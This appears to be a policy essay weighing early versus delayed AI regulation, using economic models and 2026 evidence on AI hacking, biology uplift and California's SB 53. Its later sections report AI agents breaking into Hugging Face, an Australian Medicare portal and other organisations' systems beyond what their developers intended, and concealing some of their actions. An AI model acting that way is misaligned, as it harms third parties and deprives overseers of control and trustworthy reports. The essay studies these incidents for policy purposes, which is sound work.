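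The filter rule would leave relatively little to the agency. Congress would name the danger, the remedy and the amount of uplift that triggers the rule, and the agency would supply the test and apply it. For loss of control, there is no remedy as well defined as a classifier and no agreed way to measure the danger, so a trigger written now would leave nearly everything to the agency.

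## What is lost by acting too early and by acting too late

For some dangers, such as loss of control, legislators can't yet write a good trigger, so they still face the evidence dilemma. People in this dispute mostly accept that a rule can come too early or too late, but they disagree about which mistake would do more harm and which would be easier to undo.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and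 used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later the harms were obvious, but too much else depended on cars as they were.

Amodei cites the dilemma to explain why early AI laws might have missed the real risks. Collingridge himself thought better prediction was hopeless, and concluded instead that people should make decisions whose mistakes they can discover and undo quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the features that he thought made a technology hard to correct: large units, long lead times, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres, has most of these features.

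Collingridge's advice supports some early restrictions. Calder can hold a model back for three months and still release it if nothing turns out to be wrong, but once it publishes the model's weights, nobody can take them back if there is a problem. Laws can be hard to correct too, as Amodei warned, so someone who followed his advice consistently would want both cautious releases and laws that are easy to revise, for instance through sunset clauses.

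Croy objected that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy also thought a less flexible approach could be reasonable when a problem is pressing, and gave the search for a cure for AIDS as an example. So both sides still have to forecast, even if they follow Collingridge's advice. How long Calder should hold back a useful model still depends on how likely it is to do harm and how serious the harm would be.

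*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of experience and finds that the dilemma is real but that regulators have often overcome it. New technologies frequently do harm in familiar ways, as when a new kind of factory emits pollutants that regulators already understand. In nuclear power and aviation, the worst accidents are hard to predict, but the operators are competent organisations that can build in several layers of protection. The article finds risks harder to manage when they work through newly identified mechanisms, depend on how people respond, or come from diffuse and poorly defined capabilities.

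By this account, AI is a mixed case. Few companies build frontier models, which makes control easier, and a pathogen designed with AI would still spread like other pathogens. But loss of control would be a new kind of danger, and general-purpose AI is about as diffuse as a capability can be. In the article's examples of success, regulators often let the harm grow and caught up later, as they did with dirty cars. According to the article, this works only if the damage doesn't suddenly become irreversible.

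### Why it can pay to keep a choice open

The central economics papers on irreversible choices are Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. They showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when a choice can't be undone and better information is on its way, because it leaves out the value of keeping the other option open.

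Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road is equally likely to prove worth 10 more than the forest or 6 less. The average gain is 2, so on a simple analysis the city should build it. But suppose the city will learn the forest's true value in a year, and that waiting that year would reduce the gain from the road by 1. If the city waits, it will build only in the good case, for a gain of 9. Waiting is therefore worth 4.5 on average, more than twice as much as building now.

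Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) explains how to divide a figure like this 4.5. A city that waited and learned nothing could still build the road a year late, for an average gain of 1. The other 3.5, which economists call the quasi-option value, is the value of what the city learns, given that it waits. The city should build now only if building now is worth more than the full 4.5. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

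Both sides of the AI dispute can use this result, because they disagree about which choice is irreversible. Critics of the transparency-first approach think it is letting companies build or release dangerous systems, since neither deaths nor the publication of a model's weights can be undone. They argue that governments should restrict first and learn afterwards, because they can relax a restriction that proves unnecessary.

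Defenders of transparency-first regulation argue that a binding law is hard to reverse. Companies won't get back the money they spend on complying, and licensed evaluators whose income depends on a required test will probably resist repeal of the requirement. Amodei describes transparency laws, chip export controls and data collection on AI's effects on jobs as measures that "preserve optionality".

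Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, says that in environmental policy, irreversible damage is a reason for stricter rules, while sunk costs and political inflexibility are reasons for weaker ones, and that the second effect is often larger. This gives defenders of transparency-first regulation some support, but there is no particular reason to expect the same ranking for AI. A bad law is also easier to reverse than a pandemic, since a legislature can repeal it after some wasted years and money. However, the law would certainly impose costs, while the pandemic might never happen.

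The argument for waiting also depends on new information arriving. If the city in the example would know no more about the forest next year, the quasi-option value would be zero. Casper and colleagues complain that companies choose what to reveal about their systems, which is also a reason to think waiting is worth less than it seems.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Two economic models apply this reasoning to AI, with quite different results. Both concern how fast society should adopt the technology, a slightly different question from when to pass a law.

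Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose industries can switch from an old, safe technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually turn out to have many harmful uses, which would be a disaster. Some industries that had switched would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

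In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if it does, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If one struck, half of the industries using the technology would be stuck with it. At the start, the chance of a disaster is therefore about 1% a year (0.2 × 1/20), and an industry that has adopted the technology faces about a 0.5% chance a year of being stuck. An industry should adopt the technology once its yearly gain exceeds that 0.5% multiplied by the long-run loss from being stuck. This condition becomes easier to meet as the technology improves and years pass without a disaster. After 20 such years, the chance that a disaster is still to come has fallen from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

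If the new technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. But if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster progress is a reason to adopt it sooner. They also find that unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage.

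Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. They assume that people learn about harms as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks many harms appear only in use. For example, researchers can't easily find out in a laboratory how students will behave after years of having AI do their homework. In Gans's model, wider use makes a harm more likely to be discovered.

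Suppose that using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1 but causes damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the chance it is harmful is 30%. The first period then loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4), but full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. In the 70% of cases where it is harmless, society gains another 1 in the second period, and in the other cases society stops using it. If the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, it adds 0.63 on average (0.9 × 0.7), for a total gain of 0.43. On these assumptions, society should adopt AI at once, partly to find out whether it is harmful.

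In Gans's model, if society can't stop using AI once it starts, the best choice with the same numbers is never to start. If the chance of harm were 26% instead, the best plan would be a partial rollout, to a little under half of full use, even though it couldn't be reversed.

Neither account of learning fits the most serious AI risks very well. Gans was thinking mainly of harms such as job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats. Using AI widely would be a terrible way to learn whether someone will make a biological weapon with it. Acemoglu and Lensman's approach is better suited to catastrophes, but they assume that people learn about one possible disaster at a steady rate. Every new frontier model is partly a new technology, so a year without disasters from weak models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

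Testing before a wide release can provide some of the benefits of acting early and of waiting. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies a kind of beta testing that, according to Gans, can reveal harm before adoption. Gans also reports the paper's finding that companies generally have less reason to learn about harms than society does. This is a good argument for requiring tests early, even if legislators postpone other rules.

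### Waiting while the industry grows

In both models, whoever is in charge can act on what they learn. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, asks whether policymakers will still have the political power to do so. He agrees with Gans that people learn about AI mainly by using it, but that use also makes the industry bigger, giving it more money, employees and influence over legislators. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, the industry may be able to block it. He mentions the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political contributor in the 2024 American election cycle.

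This reduces the value of waiting, because a choice is worth less if someone else can take it away. Callander proposes giving an agency authority over AI before anyone knows exactly what rules it should write. He wonders how different American finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s.

His account is a theoretical sketch, and he doesn't estimate how fast the industry's power grows. He also counts public sympathy as part of that power, and an industry can lose public sympathy. If AI frightens or annoys enough voters, strict rules may become easier to pass as the industry grows.

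### A worked example

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a danger has a 20% chance of being real and would do 100 units of damage if it is. Legislators can pass a badly aimed rule now, which would avert 30% of the damage but impose a burden of 3 units whether or not the danger is real. If they wait for clear evidence, they can write a well-aimed rule that would avert 80% of the damage and impose a burden of 1 unit only if the danger is real. Let *s* be the chance that a real danger does its damage before the later rule takes effect.

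With no rule at all, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Legislators could instead follow one of three plans:

- **Pass the early rule and never improve it.** A real danger still does 70 units of damage, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 70 + 3 = 17.
- **Wait for the later rule.** A real danger does 100 units of damage if it comes first and 20 if it doesn't, and the rule costs 1. The expected loss is 0.2 × (100*s* + 20(1 − *s*) + 1) = 4.2 + 16*s*.
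- **Pass the early rule, then replace it.** If the later rule arrives just as soon as it would have otherwise, the expected loss is 3 + 0.2 × (70*s* + 20(1 − *s*) + 1) = 7.2 + 10*s*.

| Chance that the harm comes first (*s*) | Early rule, never improved | Wait | Early rule, then replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 17 | 15.2 |
| 1 | 17 | 20.2 | 17.2 |

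If legislators can never improve an early rule, waiting is better as long as *s* is below 0.8, because 4.2 + 16*s* is then less than 17. If they can replace the early rule, acting early is better once *s* exceeds 0.5, because 7.2 + 10*s* is then less than 4.2 + 16*s*. In that case the early rule is a stopgap that costs 3 units and averts 30 units of damage if the danger is real and comes early, for an expected benefit of 0.2 × *s* × 30, or 6*s*.

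Suppose that a real danger is equally likely to strike in any month and would take two years on average to do so. Then *s* reaches 0.5 if the later rule is about 17 months away and 0.8 if it is about 39 months away, counting both the wait for evidence and the lead time.

Higher stakes strengthen the case for a stopgap much more than the case for a permanent bad rule. If the damage were 1,000 instead of 100 and the rules cost the same, the stopgap would be worth having once *s* exceeded 0.05. The permanent rule would still be worse than waiting until *s* exceeded about 0.64. Even unlimited damage would lower that threshold only to 0.625, because keeping the bad rule means giving up the much better one. So someone who fears a catastrophe has a strong reason to want early rules, but also to care whether legislators can replace them. The sceptics' position looks reasonable too if the danger is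 unlikely enough. With damage of 100 and a 10% chance that the danger is real, the stopgap is never worth its cost.

Callander's worry makes *s* larger, since a later rule that the industry blocks never comes into force. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the industry blocks the rule and, if it doesn't, a 30% chance that the harm comes before the rule. Then *s* is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the replaceable early rule is better than waiting. Supporters of disclosure laws hope to lower *s* by getting the evidence sooner. If disclosure lowered *s* from 0.6 to 0.4, waiting would become the better choice.

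The early rule might also delay the later one, as Brennan and colleagues feared a weak law would. Companies may also defend a rule they have already paid to follow. Suppose this adds *d* to the chance that the harm comes first. The third plan now has an expected loss of 7.2 + 10(*s* + *d*), and it is better than waiting only if

*s* > 0.5 + 5*d*/3.

If *d* is 0.1, the break-even point rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If *d* is 0.18, it rises to 0.8, the same as for a rule that legislators can never improve. A modest delay can therefore cancel the whole advantage of being able to replace the rule. The early rule could also speed up the later one, for example by funding an agency that hires and trains its staff in advance. If that lowered the chance by 0.1, the break-even point would fall to about 0.33.

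The details of an early rule may therefore matter as much as its date. A statute that lists particular tests is fairly close to a rule that nobody can improve. A duty to undergo outside testing, with an agency free to change the tests, is closer to a stopgap, and it leaves trained evaluators for the next rule. Liability for harm has no list of tests to go out of date. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, though it remains a weaker deterrent against the largest harms.

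## How quickly the evidence became clear, and whether disclosure laws supplied it

Waiting until a rule can be well targeted is a better plan if disclosure laws produce the evidence sooner. California's law was in force throughout 2026, so that year's events give some indication of whether disclosure laws do this. On 13 February that year, Amodei forecast that people might be certain enough of the risks "as soon as later this year". By early December he had been right about hacking and partly right about loss of control, but the evidence on biological weapons, the danger he had used as his example, was still unclear.

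### Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, less than eight weeks after the interview. It did not make the model generally available, but gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model could find previously unknown flaws, combine several of them and write working attacks without human help.

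Outsiders confirmed much of this. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other model the institute tried had done. But the testers could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT.

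The most careful review of the public evidence is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting one, since an attacker has to do both. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

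The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that people had already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model and its predecessors were all very good at finding flaws. The model's clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered.

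In June, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable". This is about right for exploitation. But Anthropic's policy summary emphasised the thousands of vulnerabilities the model had found, which Epoch AI thought was the least conclusive part of the evidence.

A careful decision-maker could have acted somewhat earlier. In January, Amodei wrote that AI-led cyberattacks had happened on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes a notable jump in hacking ability in February, with Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence took perhaps a few months to go from worrying to clear, which is fast by the standards of this dispute.

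Harm followed quickly. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the ones it had seen.

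If legislators had started work the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, their rule would have taken effect in about October, a month after the attacks began to rise. If they had waited for Amodei's June essay, it would have taken effect in December. On timing alone, this supports the critics.

It is less clear that the rule would have helped. A requirement to test frontier models before release does nothing about open models people can already download, though a duty to police resold access might have stopped some attacks. The agency's advice about ordinary security practice is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. It also fits one reason Amodei gave in January for worrying less about hacking than about biology, that defenders have a reasonable chance of keeping up.

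### The biology trial that could not settle much

In the same January essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that AI models gave substantial help in several areas relevant to biological weapons, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He thought models without safeguards were close to being able to guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making one.

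A randomised trial published in February seemed to contradict him. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a set of core tasks in a real laboratory. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

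So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 320 people in each group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and the doubling that Amodei mentioned, but not the tripling.

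So the trial and Anthropic's estimate conflict less than they seem to. They may also be about different things, since a model could greatly improve someone's plan for an experiment without making them any better at carrying it out. The trial does rule out a very large effect on laboratory work, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. It gives little guidance about the much more capable models of late 2026.

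Anthropic's later judgments did not settle the matter. According to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), in September it treated that model as having reached its lower threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. This was a sensible precaution, but a sceptical legislator wouldn't accept it as proof. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

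Legislators could act on some of the evidence about biological risk without knowing how much AI helps. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. No federal rule required such companies to screen their orders when he wrote. A screening rule would be useful whether AI triples a novice's chances of success or doesn't change them.

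### Why hacking came before biology

Amodei's example in February was bioterrorism, but the evidence he cited in June was about cyberattacks. This supports his claim that the form of a risk is hard to foresee. The evidence on cyberattacks also became clear within months, as he had said it might.

The evidence on AI-enabled hacking became clear quickly, but for reasons that mostly don't apply to biology. Testers can have a model attack a simulated network repeatedly without hurting anyone. If a model reports a flaw in a browser, an engineer can check whether it is real. Real cyberattacks are common, so a change in their number shows up within a few months. In biology, a trial needs a laboratory and months of volunteers' time, and the volunteers have to work on harmless substitutes. Real biological attacks are so rare that the first unmistakable evidence could be a successful one.

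The critics can therefore accept that Amodei was right about hacking and still reject his general policy. Evidence tends to appear sooner for dangers that cause frequent, fairly small harms than for dangers that cause rare, enormous ones. A legislature that waits for equally clear evidence of every danger will be slowest to act on the one Amodei considers worst.

Amodei may have accepted something like this by June, since he did not limit his proposed testing rule to hacking. He wrote that the broader significance of Mythos Preview was that it proved AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". That is a reasonable inference about models' general capabilities, but it is weak evidence about biology. If it was enough for a binding rule in June, the standard of proof was lower than his January essay had suggested.

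### Agents that broke into other people's systems

In January, Amodei wrote that "we do not know for sure whether autonomy risks will be a serious problem". By the time of his June essay, OpenAI's agents were already breaking into other people's systems, though the public did not know it.

The best-known case is the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had switched off its safety classifiers but meant to keep the agents off the internet. About 700 agents took part in the break-in, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known cyber incident that unreleased AI systems carried out on their own.

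Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Loss of control had previously happened mainly in contrived experiments, but within a few months it had real victims.

How alarming these incidents are depends on details that OpenAI did not publish at first. Drawing on questions by the researcher Stephen Casper, Arnold and Llerena say these include how hard it was to get out of the test environment, whether the instructions pushed the agents towards doing so, and how different the agents were from the models that the public uses. If the environment was weak and the agents were under heavy pressure to score well, the main lesson is that OpenAI should build better environments.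 The problem is much harder to fix if the agents got out of a strong environment with little encouragement. The hack did limited damage, and the agents' aim was to do well on a test.

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June is more worrying in one respect, because OpenAI had asked that agent to research medical spending, a task that has nothing to do with hacking. When the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into another agency's system. Again, the model lacked the usual safeguards and did no serious damage.

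By the autumn it was clear that AI agents sometimes act against their developers' intentions outside a laboratory. It was still uncertain whether they will do so in ways that people can't stop, which is the risk that would justify the strictest rules. Defenders of waiting can say that the warning came while the harm was small. Critics can reply that, in several cases, nobody noticed the agents until weeks later.

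### Faster progress, harder measurement

Evidence about AI risks doesn't necessarily improve as AI does. Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimate that the best models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is almost five doublings in twenty months.

The hypothetical danger discussed earlier begins when models can do 160 hours of skilled work. Models that can do 27 hours would reach that point in about nine months if their capacity doubled every 3.6 months. If lawmakers accepted the evidence today, a law that moved as fast as SB 53 would be in force in time, but one as slow as the RAISE Act would not. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that real work lags well behind such extrapolations, so lawmakers probably have more than nine months.

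Measuring all this is becoming more difficult. Finding out that a task takes a skilled person 27 hours means paying one for more than three days of work, or else estimating. Computers also can't check answers for many of the abilities that matter most in AI research, such as choosing which direction to pursue. METR tried some tasks of this kind, asking models to design tests for other AI systems and to score philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and he welcomed METR's move towards it.

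Amodei's plan assumes that people will become more certain about the risks over time. They did for hacking, but models' general ability to do research may improve faster than anyone can build tests to track it. If so, after another year of waiting, legislators would face more capable systems with no better idea of how dangerous those systems were.

### Who supplied the evidence

Disclosure laws supplied very little of the evidence described so far.

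| Evidence | When it became public | How it came out | Did a disclosure law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices | February | Hong and colleagues published it | No |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | 7 April | Anthropic announced it, and outsiders tested the model | In part, at most |
| Hugging Face hack | 16 and 21 July | The victim noticed, then OpenAI came forward | No, according to a California official |
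| Medicare portal breach | September | OpenAI emailed the Australian agency | Probably not |
| AI speeding up research at Anthropic | 5 November | METR investigated with Anthropic's consent | No |
| Rise in AI-assisted attacks | 24 November | A British agency reported what it had seen | No |

Mythos Preview is the case that most favours the law, since SB 53's requirement to publish transparency reports might have forced Anthropic to reveal something. But Anthropic was publishing "system cards" about its models, often hundreds of pages long, before the law existed. It also had commercial reasons to tell people that its model was unusually powerful.

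The evidence on loss of control first came from a victim. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to the public broadcaster KQED. OpenAI then published an account and let in outside investigators, and a wider review of its past tests found more incidents. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. If the agents had picked a less watchful target, the public might have learned of the incidents much later.

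Outside testers contributed a lot of evidence, but the companies set the terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face hack and published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. At the company's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could describe what the agents did in those 18 days but could not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier, which a legislator deciding on a duty of care would most want to know.

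METR had a similar experience at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that might speed up other AI developers. That may well be a good reason, but it applies especially to evidence about what speeds up AI research, so the public is likely to learn least about the process that could shorten everyone's deadlines. Much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't suggest better ones without seeing it. Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, and readers largely have to take METR's word for that.

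Whistleblowers also supplied some evidence. In September, organisations including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders, citing the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". The letter, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. SB 53 was supposed to make whistleblowing safer, but late amendments narrowed who it protects and weakened some safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

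### SB 53's first year

California's legislators wrote in their law's findings, which AGORA reproduces, that timely incident reporting was "essential" for keeping public authorities informed of ongoing and emerging risks. The Hugging Face hack was the law's first major test, but the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

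Arnold and Llerena explain why. Their analysis also applies to New York and Illinois, because all three states define a reportable incident in the same words. Only the category for deception by a model, which doesn't require actual harm, could have applied. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking rather than deception, so the law's exception for tests arguably did not cover the hack. In July it was uncertain whether the agents had deceived anyone. It would be hardest to show that a break-in that did little damage had raised the risk of mass casualties.

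METR's investigation found that the agents had concealed some of what they did, which strengthens the case that they were deceptive. But METR's report came out more than two weeks after Snow had spoken. A company often can't tell whether an incident is reportable until someone has investigated it, yet the report is meant to prompt that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report anything that is unexpected, that reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that exposes a security failure, even if nobody was hurt.

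California would have learned little from a report in any case. As CounselStack reproduces the statute, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These details would have left most of Casper's questions unanswered.

Nobody outside the government can yet say how many reports California has received, if any, because the first public summary isn't due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If a committee chair can't find out, the law has so far produced little visible evidence, though the state's confidential files may contain more.

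SB 53's requirement that companies publish their safety plans worked better. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's plan called for special safeguards against misbehaviour in models with high hacking ability. The Midas Project said the new model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI disputed the charge. Whoever was right, an outside group could compare a company's conduct with its written promises and point to a law that made them binding. But the evidence was more about whether the company had kept its promises than about how dangerous its model was.

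The law may also have encouraged disclosure in ways that nobody can observe. A company that can be fined for misleading the public about catastrophic risks has some reason to admit an embarrassing incident before someone else reveals it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in a year when SB 53 was in force. But they may have done so because Hugging Face had already gone public, or because they expected journalists to find out, and there is no good way to separate these motives.

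A stronger law might have done more. Senator Wiener, who is running for Congress, told Mission Local he believed that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the hack. He has a point, because SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own, in ways no user had requested, as a possible safety incident even if nobody was hurt. But OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the company could have contested that, much as it could under SB 53. The bill's yearly audits, due to start in January 2026, support his case better, because an auditor doesn't have to wait for a company to decide that an incident qualifies.

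This weakens the argument that legislatures should start with disclosure to get evidence. A binding law can also produce evidence, and mandatory audits would probably have produced more in 2026 than incident reports did. Casper and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025, calling for early rules on how companies assess risk.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report written with Scott Singer and eleven others, assesses SB 53's first year more favourably. Singer also helped to write the California report on which the law drew. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a critical first step and argues that its early details will matter for years, including how closely a safety plan must describe a company's practices and how officials sort through incident reports. It says that once-hypothetical risks became "serious, documented concerns" during the year, citing models that found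 unknown software flaws and models that gained unauthorised access to databases. Yet the main public evidence for both came from voluntary announcements, outside testing and victims.

They do accept that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state government drew the same conclusion eight days later, when the governor's office recommended wider incident reporting after "dozens of recent incidents" (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, was by then asking California to toughen the law that replaced it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

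SB 53 was meant to reveal dangers that people had not anticipated, but it missed the first big one because its drafters had not foreseen that kind of incident. A defender could reply that the law is young and that legislators can now widen the incident categories, which they wrote before anyone had seen an incident like this one. Amodei thinks regulation should work this way.

### Ninety-two days from Medicare to the prime minister

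The Medicare breach is the best-documented case of how long evidence can take to reach a government, because the Australian parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
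| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

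OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information. Within days, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

Albanese's complaint is fair but incomplete. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and the Australian government then took nine more days to tell its own leaders. If an Australian law had copied California's deadline and covered this incident, which California's definition probably wouldn't, OpenAI would have had to report within 15 days of discovery, by 27 August. The total delay would have fallen from 92 days to about 78. New York's 72-hour deadline would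 have cut it to about 66 days.

As far as the documents show, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for the first 54 days. It found out from a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and documented the breach about three weeks after it admitted to the Hugging Face hack. A reporting deadline could not have shortened those 54 days, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A legal duty to monitor agents while they work could have shortened them, but that would be a binding safety rule.

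## How quickly lawmakers acted once the evidence was in

A legal duty to monitor agents would need a new law, and Amodei's plan depended on such laws coming quickly. In February he told Patel that lawmakers would have to "act very fast" once people were more certain of the risks. By early December 2026, eight months had passed since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and six since Amodei called for binding regulation. No US federal law yet sets binding safety rules for frontier models, and Congress has passed none of the several bills that would.

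### From April to December

The Trump administration changed course first. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and that its main response had been to try to preempt state safety laws. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic's announcement in April. By early June, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security that relied on voluntary reviews of models.

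Congress started drafting soon afterwards. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and checks by private evaluators, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that the preemption made the draft, as written, worse than nothing.

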